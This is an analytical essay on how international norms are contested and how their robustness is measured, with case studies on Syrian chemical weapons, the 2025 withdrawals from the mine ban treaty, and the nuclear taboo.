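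Antje Wiener, a leading theorist of contestation, argues by contrast that an undisputed norm can look settled and still lack legitimacy because one group has imposed it on the others. People from different countries and professions bring different understandings to the same norm, and may not discover this until they argue about it. By working through their disagreements, the people subject to a norm can make it their own. *Contested Freedom of the Moderns* calls contestation the "glue" of societies and orders.

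Wiener says this requires the parties to have a shared setting and repeated contact over a long period, and she accepts that there can be too much contestation. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann fairly criticize this work for not saying how much is too much, since without a threshold almost any outcome would fit the argument.

García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, uses Wiener's theory to revise the last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle. She argues that an internalised norm has formal validity, social recognition and cultural acceptance, but that people still dispute it and do not obey it as a matter of course. In her view, this describes the ban on torture better than the older account. If she is right, researchers should not treat the absence of debate as the highest level of robustness.

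Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* (2022) goes further, arguing that even outright rejection can stabilise a norm. Governments that reject a norm usually explain why, and so state what they take it to mean. But this concerns the norm's clarity more than its strength, since a ban that every government understood but most rejected would have almost no force, however clear it was.

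McKeown and Wiener are partly measuring different things, since McKeown asks whether people can still imagine breaking the norm and Wiener asks whether they regard it as legitimate. Public argument could make breaking the norm easier to imagine while also leading more people to regard the norm as legitimate. Even so, McKeown's "always" seems too strong, because Kouchner's proposal for Myanmar did no obvious harm to the responsibility to protect.

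### Exceptions, disguises and silent dissent

States can greatly narrow a norm without anyone disputing its validity. If governments agree on five successive exceptions to a ban, and each removes a fifth of the situations the ban still covers, the ban ends up covering about a third of what it originally did. Each dispute concerns the ban's application and ends in agreement, so a researcher who studied the disputes one at a time might record five successes.

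Narrowing a norm isn't always bad for it, because, as Stimmer points out, more states may accept a norm that covers fewer situations. She argues that the harm is clear when exceptions weaken the norm in situations where states had always agreed that it applied. It also matters who wants the exceptions. If they cover the few situations in which states are tempted to break the ban, the rest of the ban may prohibit only things that nobody wanted to do.

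An agreement that clarifies one norm may also narrow another. In the 1980s and 1990s many governments disputed the American view that a state could strike back militarily at a country after a terrorist attack. After September 2001 most of them accepted that the right of self-defence covered attacking a state that willingly harboured the terrorists. This clarified and widened the right of self-defence but narrowed the general ban on using force.

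A government may also present a challenge to a norm's validity as a question of interpretation, as Lesch and colleagues acknowledge. They cite conservative American administrations that used the language of human rights to oppose women's reproductive rights. The American definition of torture may be another example. One way to check is to ask what the government would still count as a violation. If its reading permits everything it wants to do and forbids only what it would never have done, the norm so interpreted hardly constrains it.

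Some actors challenge a norm without saying anything. *The dynamics of dissent* (Stimmer and Wisken, 2019) distinguishes discursive contestation, in which actors debate a norm, from behavioural contestation, in which they implement it in a way that reflects a different understanding of it. Researchers often miss behavioural contestation because it leaves no speeches to code. It turns into open debate if others notice the practice and object.

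*China vs the WHO* (2019) argues that a government or organisation can promote a controversial view of a norm by acting without explanation, and so avoid the social consequences of stating that view. The paper's example is the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003. Chinese authorities withheld information for months, while the World Health Organization (WHO) warned travellers away from affected areas, although its rules did not clearly authorise this. In 2005, WHO member states revised the international health rules to give the organisation more authority in emergencies. Supporters of this change could point to the WHO's conduct during the outbreak as a practical example.

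A breach is behavioural contestation only if it expresses a different view of the norm. Evidence of such a view might include training manuals, standing procedures, or the same conduct in many similar cases. Stimmer also describes covert exceptionalism, in which a government praises the accepted reading of a norm while secretly acting inconsistently with it. If other governments know and say nothing, their silence weakens the earlier agreement about what the norm requires.

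### Agreement on reasons and on action

Stimmer objects to the distinction between validity and application mainly because researchers have to decide what a norm's core is, and their decision can determine the result. Defining the core as it stood when states created the norm limits this discretion, but it also treats later changes in meaning as departures. She proposes looking instead at what states agree on. In a dispute, a government offers a justification based on a norm (a "frame") and says what should be done (a "claim"). Others may accept both, neither, or only one.

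| Outcome | Do states agree on the justification? | Do they agree on the action? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clarification | Yes | Yes | Self-defence against the Taliban government after September 2001 |
| Norm recognition | Yes | No | Legal rights of terrorism suspects under United Nations sanctions |
| Norm neglect | No | Yes | The no-fly zone over Libya in 2011 |
| Norm impasse | No | No | Kosovo's independence |

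Clarification strengthens a norm most, because states then know which rule applies and what it requires. Widespread rejection of a new reading can also clarify a norm if the state that proposed the reading gives it up, as happened with torture.

In norm recognition, states accept the same justification but draw different conclusions from it. The Security Council, for example, eventually agreed that people on its list of terrorism suspects deserved a fair way to challenge their listing. It appointed an independent ombudsperson to review their cases, while the European Court of Justice wanted a court to review them. This disagreement has been fairly stable, because neither solution obviously contradicts the principle.

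Agreement on a justification can also force a state to change its position. In 2002 the United States wanted lasting immunity from the International Criminal Court for its peacekeepers. Other members of the Security Council pointed to an article in the court's statute that allowed only one-year deferrals. The United States accepted that the article applied but argued that the deferral could renew automatically. Its opponents cited the records of the article's negotiation, and the United States settled for one year at a time.

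Norm neglect is less stable. Western governments invoked the responsibility to protect to justify the no-fly zone in Libya. China and Russia let the resolution pass but cited special circumstances and the wishes of regional organisations. When Syria came up, they could therefore say they had never accepted a general principle. A researcher who counted votes would have recorded broad support for the responsibility to protect in 2011 and been surprised by their position on Syria.

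An impasse does the most damage if it lasts. The United States recognised Kosovo as a unique case, while Russia insisted on Serbia's territorial integrity, so other would-be states still can't tell which rule applies to them. An impasse can also end quickly, as when the United States and Brazil disagreed in 2001 over whether patent rules allowed emergency measures to supply HIV drugs. The United States soon dropped its case, and trade ministers agreed in Doha that HIV could count as a health emergency.

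Some disputes are about the facts of a case and hardly concern the norm. When the United States bombed Syrian forces in 2017 after a chemical attack, Russia condemned the strikes and questioned whether the Syrian government had carried out the attack, but it did not defend chemical weapons. Such a dispute harms a norm less than a disagreement between states that accept the same facts, because the states might judge the case the same way if they agreed on what had happened.

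### Coding four statements

Consider the norm that armies must not attack hospitals. After an air strike, officials might say any of the following.

| Statement | What the speaker disputes | Likely code |
|---|---|---|
| "We hit a barracks. The hospital had moved out in March." | The facts | Applicatory, if the coder counts it at all |
| "The rule protects marked hospitals, and this clinic had no markings." | What the norm covers | Applicatory |
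| "We respect the rule, but a hospital that sends soldiers back to the front loses its protection." | Presented as an exception | Validity |
| "Our duty to protect our own people comes before the safety of enemy clinics." | Which norm has priority | Depends on the coding rule |

The Geneva Conventions protect military hospitals so that they can treat wounded soldiers, some of whom will recover and fight again. The exception proposed in the statement about soldiers would therefore cover nearly every military hospital. A coder who considers this consequence will treat the statement as a challenge to the norm's validity, while one who codes only the wording will call it applicatory because it sounds like an interpretation.

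The statement about priority is harder to classify. Günther would treat a clash between two valid norms in a particular case as a question of application, as with the promise and the injured neighbour. If the official means that the duty to protect one's own people always comes first, the claim is general and disputes the norm's validity. But Stimmer reports that the 2023 study coded statements as validity contestation if they placed another norm above the responsibility to protect. Under that rule, a government could count as rejecting a norm when it only thought that another norm mattered more in that case.

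Stimmer suggests that, in practice, validity contestation corresponds to disagreement over the justification and applicatory contestation to disagreement over the action. The statement about markings doesn't fit this neatly, because Lesch and colleagues classify a dispute about the meaning of a norm's terms as applicatory. Stimmer would classify it as a disagreement over the justification, since the parties interpret the rule itself differently. To identify the outcome, she would also need to know how other governments replied. If they agreed that the rule protects only marked hospitals but said that the pilots should still have given a warning, the outcome would be norm recognition.

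A coder who relies on wording and treats clashes of norms as questions of application would find no validity challenges among the four statements, while one who looks at consequences and follows the 2023 rule would find two. Counts of validity challenges are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also publish the statements and their coding rules.

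## Reactions to violations and the decline of norms

When a government breaks a norm, both its excuses and other governments' responses are evidence of how robust the norm is. The responses help to show whether those governments still hold the norm.

### Why a violation is informative

Supporters of a norm can praise it without risk until someone breaks it. They must then choose between objecting, which may annoy a trading partner or an ally, and letting the violation pass.

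Suppose a researcher thinks a norm is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong norm gets through a year without a violation 90 per cent of the time, and a weak one 80 per cent of the time. One quiet year should raise her estimate that the norm is strong only from 50 to 53 per cent. If a state breaks the norm instead, her estimate should fall to 33 per cent. But suppose most other states would condemn the breach 90 per cent of the time under a strong norm and 20 per cent of the time under a weak one. If they condemn it, her estimate rises to 69 per cent, which is higher than before the breach. If they don't, it falls to 6 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, she would need about seven quiet years in a row to reach 69 per cent.

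The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why counting years or breaches isn't enough to measure durability. They don't account for the fact that reactions can change a norm as well as provide evidence about it. Governments that see a violator go unpunished may conclude that others no longer care about the norm, and expect less compliance from each other.

Researchers also have to decide whose reaction matters. McKeown based much of his case for the decline of the norm against torture on the American public's apathy. In the 2012 Duck of Minerva blog post *death to norms*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that the right indicator was how other states reacted, because the norm mainly defines what kind of state a country is in their eyes. That seems right for an international norm, although a public that doesn't mind torture makes it easier for the next government to try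 it.

### A scale of reactions

Reactions can be ranked by how much they ask of the state that reacts.

| Reaction | What other states do | What it is evidence of | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing in public | They don't hold the norm, or don't think it applies | They may not know of the breach, may fear the violator, or may have complained in private |
| Regret | Express disappointment without calling the act wrong | They would like the norm to hold but accept the violator's right or excuse | Joint statements often use the mildest words that everyone will sign |
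| Condemnation | Say that the violator did wrong | They still hold the norm, at least in public | Condemning an enemy costs little |
| Costly sanction | Give up trade, money or security to punish the violator | They will pay to uphold the norm | They may have wanted to hurt the violator anyway |

The scale ranks reactions but doesn't measure the distances between them, so averaging one sanction and three silences into "regret" makes no sense. Recording who reacted and their relationship to the violator is more useful. One government that condemns an ally provides better evidence about the norm's robustness than ten that condemn a rival, and the best evidence comes from governments that respond to the same act in the same way whoever commits it.

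### Chemical weapons in Syria

The norm against chemical weapons had survived Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia, and since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention had banned possession as well as use. In July 2012, during Syria's civil war, a Syrian official said that the government would use such weapons only against foreign aggressors, never against Syrians. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held Damascus suburbs. Estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred to about 1,400.

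President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels, and its ally Russia supported this account. The United States prepared to bomb Syria, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and President Obama asked Congress for approval. Before Congress voted, Washington and Moscow agreed that Syria should give up its chemical arsenal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously. By the summer of 2014, foreign ships had taken away about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

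By then, attacks with chlorine had begun. Chlorine is legal to own because industry needs it, but illegal to use as a weapon. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, appointed investigators to identify who was responsible. They blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Assad called the Khan Shaykhun attack a fabrication, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The United States bombed a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun. It struck again in April 2018, with Britain and France, after an attack on the town of Douma.

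With the Security Council blocked, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 in 2018 to let inspectors from the convention's own organisation assign blame. In 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote there, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, for reasons that had little to do with chemical weapons. The new government promised to help find and destroy what remained of the chemical programme.

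Some scholars have read these events as proof of the norm's strength, and others as damage to it. Those who see strength can point out that nobody involved defended chemical weapons, and that the government and the rebels accused each other of using them, which would have been pointless if the charge carried no shame. By the summer of 2013 the war had killed about 100,000 people, nearly all with ordinary weapons, and those deaths had not led Washington to prepare an attack on the government. The chemical attack on Ghouta added at most about 1.4 per cent to that total, and within weeks Syria had agreed to give up its chemical weapons. No government left the Chemical Weapons Convention because of Syria.

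The main evidence that the norm against chemical weapons was damaged is Syria's conduct after it joined the treaty and disarmed. Its government gassed people for years, stayed in power, kept its main ally, and lost little more than some aircraft and its voting rights under the treaty. Other governments could conclude that using chlorine is less likely to be punished than using sarin, and that an ally with a veto can stop an investigation. Russia disputed only whether Syria had broken the norm, not the norm itself, but a norm is hard to enforce if states can't agree on whether anyone has broken it.

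These readings are largely compatible, since one is mostly about what states expect and the other about what restrains a violator. The reactions ranged from silence to military force, depending on the year and the state, and a single score for "the reaction to Syria" would hide this variation. The reactions are also weaker evidence than their severity suggests, because the three countries that bombed Syria already wanted Assad gone. The votes of 2018 and 2021 may be better evidence, because dozens of states with smaller stakes in the war took part.

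Syria's denials matter too. Carpenter observes that claiming a norm doesn't apply differs from breaking it and trying to deny the violation. She wondered whether activists were wise to press the Obama administration to explain its policy on killing terrorism suspects, since a government forced to explain itself might openly claim a right to do what it had so far done quietly. Assad's government never claimed a right to use gas, so it gave other governments no argument they could repeat.

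### How norms disappear

Panke and Petersohn ask when a challenge abolishes a norm and when it only narrows it. Challengers frequently try to negotiate a change to a norm that belongs to an international organisation or a treaty regime. With other norms, they stop complying and wait to see who follows. In both cases, challengers who are stronger than the norm's defenders have a good chance of winning. When they win, they abolish precise norms in changing environments, such as the rule on submarine warfare, but only narrow vague norms in stable environments.

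Percy and Sandholtz reply that norms almost never die, if dying means to "cease to exist in any form". They allow an exception when a whole area of social life vanishes along with its rules. Otherwise, they say, norms become obsolete and fall out of use, give way to a replacement, or survive in a modified form.

One example is the norm that a state should declare war before fighting one. Governments have hardly ever done so since 1945, so the norm appears to have died. But the United Nations Charter banned most wars, which left little use for a rule about the proper way to start one. The Charter also told states that fight in self-defence to report to the Security Council, and this requirement now serves part of the old norm's purpose, which was to give public notice.

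Very few norms could meet this definition of death, even among those that no longer restrain anyone. Percy and Sandholtz's claim is also hard to refute at any particular time, because they allow for norms that decline and later return. Panke and Petersohn's account is easier to test, but testing it requires a measure of the two sides' strength that doesn't depend on who won.

### Leaving the mine treaty

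Until 2025 no state had left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That March the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving, and two weeks later Finland announced that it planned to leave too. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, and the last of the five, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

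Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that all five cited the growing threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty while it fought Russia. It probably took this unusual step because a state can give notice of withdrawal during an armed conflict, but the withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends.

By the end of 2026 the treaty had 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Three states (Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga) had joined and five had left, a net loss of two members, or about 1 per cent. Measuring concordance by counting members would therefore show only a small decline.

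The result is very different among the states with most reason to want mines. Eight members had a land border with Russia at the start of 2025, including Russia's ally Belarus. Of the other seven, five have left and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, which leaves only Norway. But the danger of war doesn't always lead a state to reject the ban, since Lebanon joined during a conflict on its own territory.

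Some of the states that left the treaty plan to acquire mines. Finland joined in 2012, destroyed about a million mines, and plans to start producing another million in 2028. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from its own manufacturers, and Polish officials have raised the possibility of laying mines along the border and exporting them to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's planned purchase alone would equal roughly a quarter of the approximately 55 million mines that treaty members have destroyed since the treaty began.

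Casualty figures are a poor measure of the strength of the norm against landmines. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Newly laid mines caused some of these casualties, particularly in Myanmar, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. But casualties in Syria rose by more than half because refugees were returning to land that was already contaminated.

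### How the other members reacted

When the members met in Geneva in December 2025, they "noted with regret" in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) that five of them had decided to leave, "exercising their national sovereignty". They also took note of the five's reasons and of their promises to respect the laws of war and keep supporting mine clearance. They imposed no penalty. On the scale of reactions this is regret, though the wording may understate what many governments thought. The five were still members and attended the meeting, so the others probably had to find wording the five would accept. Many states called on them to reverse their decision, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, and humanitarian organisations condemned it.

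The members were firmer with Ukraine, declaring that the treaty does not allow a state to suspend it. Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia sent formal objections to the United Nations, Ireland objected to Ukraine directly, and four other governments sent messages or made statements about the suspension. This response does not fit well on the scale of reactions, because the members rejected Ukraine's claim but did not condemn Ukraine by name, and invited it to keep talking.

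Norway and Belgium's objections are quite good evidence that the norm still matters to them. Both were arming Ukraine against Russia, so objecting to Ukraine's conduct was more awkward for them than condemning Russia's mines. Norwegian People's Aid argued that accepting the suspension would have let states put aside their obligations in wartime, when civilians most need the protection. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has continued to produce and use new mines despite the objections, dropping some of them from drones.

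Members that deny using mines support the norm in another way. In 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines that had injured Thai soldiers on their border. Cambodia said the mines were left over from earlier wars. Both countries are members and gave their accounts to the Geneva meeting. Like Syria, Cambodia disputed the facts and did not claim a right to use the weapon.

### A rejection or an exception?

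The five states that left the treaty cited their own position next to Russia, which sounds like a plea for an exception rather than a claim that every state should be free to lay mines. But the treaty prohibits members from using mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations, so its drafters had already considered and rejected the argument from necessity. States with no enemy have little need for anti-personnel mines, so if every state that fears invasion may have them, the ban mainly covers states that wouldn't have used them.

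The withdrawals look more like a challenge to the norm's validity than a dispute about its application, at least if the norm is "no state should use anti-personnel mines". If the norm is the older and weaker one that armies must protect civilians from the mines they lay, the five states still accept it. Their promise to respect the laws of war suggests that they have moved from the first norm to the second. Estonia differs slightly from the others, because Human Rights Watch names Finland, Latvia and Lithuania as intending to develop or acquire mines and lists Poland among the likely producers, but mentions no such plan by Estonia.

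Ukraine framed its suspension as an exception, since it still calls itself a member and blames Russia's extensive use of mines. But if any state at war could do the same, a ban meant for all circumstances would apply only in peacetime. As with the proposed exception for hospitals, how the suspension is coded would depend on whether the coder looked at its wording or its consequences.

Panke and Petersohn's account partly fits the withdrawals. The ban is precise and Europe's security has changed, so governments that wanted mines could not reinterpret the rule and had to break with it openly. The account fits less well with the way they broke with it, because Panke and Petersohn would expect challengers to negotiate when a norm belongs to a treaty with regular meetings, and the five withdrew without seriously trying to change the text. Whether the account predicts the norm's death depends on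 who counts as a challenger. The five European states that left are weaker than the 162 that remain. If China, India, Russia and the United States, which never joined, also count, the challengers have most of the world's military power.

Percy and Sandholtz would probably call this a case of modification. Most member states remain, and they met, objected and condemned the use of mines by any actor. Eighteen of them reaffirmed their commitment in a joint statement delivered by Mexico, *Championing Humanitarian Disarmament and Mine Action*. At the end of 2026, "modification" is more accurate than "death". It would become less convincing if states in other dangerous regions followed the five that left, because a norm that applies only to safe countries would have changed so much that its old name would be misleading.

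McKeown thought that norms can survive violations as long as the violators lack moral authority. Finland and Estonia have much better reputations for respecting international law than Russia does, so on his view their exit from the ban should hurt it more than Russia's far greater use of mines. Carpenter was not persuaded, because a respected state that breaks a norm may lose its own standing and leave the norm intact. The mild reaction to the exits favours McKeown. The other members expressed regret, but the five states that left lost very little standing, and a government elsewhere that wants mines can now cite Finland as a precedent.

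### Norm clusters

A weakened norm may last longer if it has others around it. Lantis and Wunderlich (2018), in *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*, define a norm cluster as a collection of "aligned, but distinct norms or principles" at the centre of a regime. A challenge to one norm does less harm, they argue, when the cluster is cohesive and has strong institutions and legal rules. They therefore separate the robustness of a single norm from the resiliency of the cluster. (Other scholars use "norm cluster" for something else. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe Carla Winston's version, in which the parts are a problem, a value and a behaviour, and different states can combine them differently.)

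Lantis and Wunderlich compare two norms. The norm of nuclear disarmament is part of the regime around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament, and all may use nuclear energy peacefully. The nuclear powers have kept their promise badly, and a 2015 conference to review the treaty ended without agreement. But states angry about disarmament still had reasons to stay in the treaty, because they wanted its inspections and its ban on new nuclear powers. The norm against assassinating foreign adversaries has no such regime. When the United States began killing terrorism suspects with drones after 2001, no treaty body was responsible for reviewing its claim that this was lawful warfare rather than assassination.

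Lantis and Wunderlich conclude that resilient structures help clusters to last. Two cases can't establish this firmly, especially as nuclear weapons and assassinations differ in so many other ways. Even within a resilient regime, the nuclear powers have not disarmed, so a cluster may keep a neglected norm on the agenda for decades without anyone following it.

Syria is perhaps a clearer example of how institutions can support a norm. Russia could end an investigation that depended on the Security Council, but it had no veto in the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members of that organisation could then have their own inspectors identify those responsible. Without it, the official search might have ended in 2017.

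The mine treaty also contains several norms. Besides giving up mines, its members must destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims. Croatia finished clearing its territory in March 2026, a few weeks after Poland's withdrawal took effect, and the five departing states promised to keep supporting this work. The duties to clear land and help victims may therefore outlast the ban on use in those countries. They could also make it easier for those states to rejoin the treaty, though a state with millions of new mines would first have to destroy them.

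Links between norms can also spread damage. Fehl and Rosert (2020) argue in *It's Complicated* that relations between norms increasingly affect how each one develops, because there are now so many norms. Norwegian People's Aid (2025) warned the Geneva meeting that if states could suspend the mine treaty, every disarmament treaty would be at risk, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, the mine treaty inspired the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect on 6 March 2025, less than two weeks before the four defence ministers recommended leaving the mine treaty.

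## Telling a norm of restraint apart from self-interest

Finland, Poland and the Baltic states kept to the mine ban until they began to fear invasion, so their earlier compliance may have owed as much to feeling safe as to the norm. The same doubt applies to the best-known case of restraint in modern war. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Tannenwald (1999) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that this is partly because of a norm against using such weapons first. Sceptics answer that leaders feared retaliation, or that the bombs were not much use.

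### Four explanations

Deterrence is the most familiar explanation for why governments don't use nuclear weapons. A government that would lose its own cities in retaliation needs no norm to hold it back. Other explanations are the weapons' low military value and practical obstacles such as a shortage of bombs. Some scholars think leaders keep up a tradition of non-use out of prudence, because one use would encourage others. According to the taboo account, leaders hold back because they, or people whose support they need, think using nuclear weapons is wrong.

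| Explanation | When states should hold back | What officials should say in private | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | When the target or its allies can retaliate | "They would hit us back" | A target that cannot retaliate |
| Low military value | When other weapons work as well | "There are no good targets" | A nuclear weapon that does the job better |
| Prudent tradition | When the precedent would cost more than the attack would gain | "Others would do it next" | Very high stakes, or someone else's first use |
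| Taboo | Nearly always, even when use would pay | "We don't do that", or nothing at all | Loss of the belief that nuclear weapons are different |

Deterrence leaves much of the non-use of nuclear weapons unexplained. Only the United States had nuclear weapons until 1949, and for some years afterwards the Soviet Union could do little damage to American territory. Later, the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, and neither used nuclear weapons even though its enemy had none.

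Tannenwald adds that non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear ones, perhaps because they counted on the norm to protect them. Argentina, for example, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. This is weaker evidence, because even without a norm, the Argentine junta could have judged that Britain would not destroy a city over islands with fewer than two thousand inhabitants.

Low military value explains more of these cases, since nuclear bombs are poorly suited to fighting guerrillas or recovering islands. But it shares some predictions with the taboo account. From the Kennedy years onwards, the United States bought conventional alternatives to its nuclear weapons, as it would have done whether Soviet parity or public disgust had made those weapons unusable. Researchers can't separate the explanations by looking at conduct alone, so they have to look at the reasons officials gave.

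### Evidence from the archives

Tannenwald compared American decisions about using nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam, and in the 1991 war against Iraq. In each case, she argues, the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. She searched minutes, memoirs and interviews for "taboo talk", meaning references to a ban on nuclear use. Some officials worried about how other people would react if they broke the ban, while others thought nuclear use was simply wrong. She also asked whether the burden of proof fell on the officials who wanted to use the bomb or on those who didn't.

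In 1945 there was little sign of a norm against using the atomic bomb. Most officials who knew about it assumed that the United States would use it once it was ready. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. After the war, 80 per cent of Americans surveyed supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Five years later, attitudes had changed. In November 1950, as Chinese troops were driving American forces back in Korea, President Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using the bomb. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had practical objections because the stockpile was small, Europe mattered more, and Korea seemed to offer few targets. But a State Department official warned that the kind of weapon mattered to world opinion, which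 would respond very differently to atomic bombing than to conventional bombing even if the military results were identical.

The records from 1953 are stronger evidence, because President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to be free to use atomic bombs. By then the United States had more than a thousand. The National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, discussed using them seven times that spring. At one meeting Eisenhower agreed with Dulles that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". Dulles conceded that, given world opinion, they could not use an atomic bomb at present, a remark that stayed classified until 1996.

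An official who resents a constraint has no motive to invent it, and officials in a secret meeting aren't speaking to impress foreigners. The minutes are therefore strong evidence that many people outside the room held the norm, but weaker evidence that it prevented an attack. In May the council approved a contingency plan to attack China the following year if peace talks failed, using mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and atomic weapons to kill them. China accepted terms within weeks. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo gave other things time to happen, and the record supports about that much.

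By the 1960s some officials held the norm themselves. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, said that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy relied on the threat to do so. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, spoke to State Department planners about hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would merely propel metal projectiles, with only conventional effects on the target. The planners objected unanimously, even to a design in which the explosion would take place in the United States.

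If the planners had been worried only about fallout or dead civilians, Cohen's designs should have won some of them over. Low military value doesn't explain their reaction either, since he presented the weapons as more effective than ordinary bombs. The taboo account does explain it, though so does concern for precedent, because even a harmless nuclear explosion would have broken the tradition. (The story comes from Cohen's own memoir, and he was a frustrated salesman.)

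In Vietnam too, officials had other motives for restraint. They feared that nuclear use would bring China into the war. President Nixon, who seems to have had few moral objections to nuclear use, had his staff prepare a massive offensive called Duck Hook in 1969, along with a separate secret study of nuclear strikes on the railways from China. He cancelled the offensive after huge protests against the war. Tannenwald takes this as a case of a leader constrained by a norm that others held. But the protesters objected to the whole war, so they might also have stopped a purely conventional Duck Hook.

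During the 1991 Gulf War, American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush had decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with them even if Iraq used chemical weapons. When the defence secretary raised nuclear options, Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." His reply looks like evidence of a taboo in the full sense, but his memoir also says that he ordered a study of the nuclear options. It found that seriously damaging a single dispersed Iraqi division would take a considerable number of nuclear weapons, which left him in no doubt that they were impractical. Powell's account therefore provides evidence for both the taboo and self-interest. The war was also a weak test of the taboo, because the United States and its allies expected to win with conventional weapons.

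### When judgements of usefulness depend on the norm

Tannenwald doubts that researchers can cleanly subtract the military reasons for restraint and attribute the rest to the norm. In Korea, generals tended to find suitable targets if they favoured nuclear use and none if they opposed it. Hardly anyone argued that the targets were excellent but that the United States should not use nuclear weapons on them. In 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University reported many large targets but found that American forces were badly prepared to hit them. This was partly because Truman had shown little enthusiasm for treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

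The belief that a weapon shouldn't be used may lead to the conclusion that it can't be used effectively. The influence can also run the other way, because a general who thinks a weapon useless loses nothing by also calling it immoral. One way to tell is to check which reason appeared first. If officials avoided preparing for nuclear war in 1947 and found in 1951 that they couldn't fight one, the lack of preparation is not an independent cause of restraint.

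All four cases also concern the United States, which Tannenwald accepts may be an easy case for a norm because its leaders answer to voters. She thinks the taboo probably operates in other democracies, most of which have been more hostile to nuclear weapons. She offers no comparable archival evidence for the Soviet Union or China.

### Taboo or tradition

The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use" to "taboo". He argues that leaders have held back because using nuclear weapons would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow, and that this restraint became an informal norm over time, though one weaker than a taboo. Scott Sagan of Stanford University has also argued that prudence explains more than moral revulsion does. A taboo in the anthropological sense forbids even talking about the act, whereas nuclear powers plan and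 train for nuclear use. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2024 article on the logics of non-use, describes how Kennedy's advisers gave him a four-phase plan during the Berlin crisis of 1961 whose last phase included general nuclear war.

Despite her title, Tannenwald accepts that the norm of the 1950s was not yet a taboo, and she calls it "not (yet) a fully robust norm" even in the 1990s. She also reports little sign that American officials in the early 1950s worried about showing others that nuclear weapons were usable. That concern became prominent only in the 1960s, as more countries seemed likely to acquire the bomb. This counts against fear of setting a precedent as the original motive for restraint, although the officials' worry about losing allies fits Paul's emphasis on reputation quite well.

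The two accounts lead to different predictions about what would happen after a nuclear attack. People who think nuclear use is wrong could go on thinking so, and might condemn the next attack even more strongly. A leader who held back only to avoid setting a precedent would lose that reason once someone else had set it. A tradition based on self-interest should also break more easily when the stakes are high, because leaders would weigh what they could gain from nuclear use against what they could lose.

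Paul and Tannenwald mainly disagree about why leaders follow the norm and how much pressure it could take, and less about whether it exists. Tannenwald observed in a 2005 article that rationalists could easily account for a taboo as a sensible social convention about weapons that nobody can defend against. But nobody is tempted to break a convention in the strict sense, and Eisenhower was plainly tempted to use nuclear weapons. The precedent set by a nuclear attack also matters only if others regard non-use as a rule that the attack would weaken. If governments expect one another not to use nuclear weapons and would condemn a state that did, they share a norm whatever their motives.

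### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used one to test whether Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building nuclear weapons in a laboratory in Syria and that the United States could attack it with nuclear or conventional missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version.

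In a survey experiment by Press and colleagues, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one when the two were equally effective. About half preferred the nuclear strike when the conventional one had a 45 per cent chance of success. The researchers conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and decides mostly on military usefulness. Respondents who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly afraid of setting a precedent, which fits a tradition of non-use better than a taboo.

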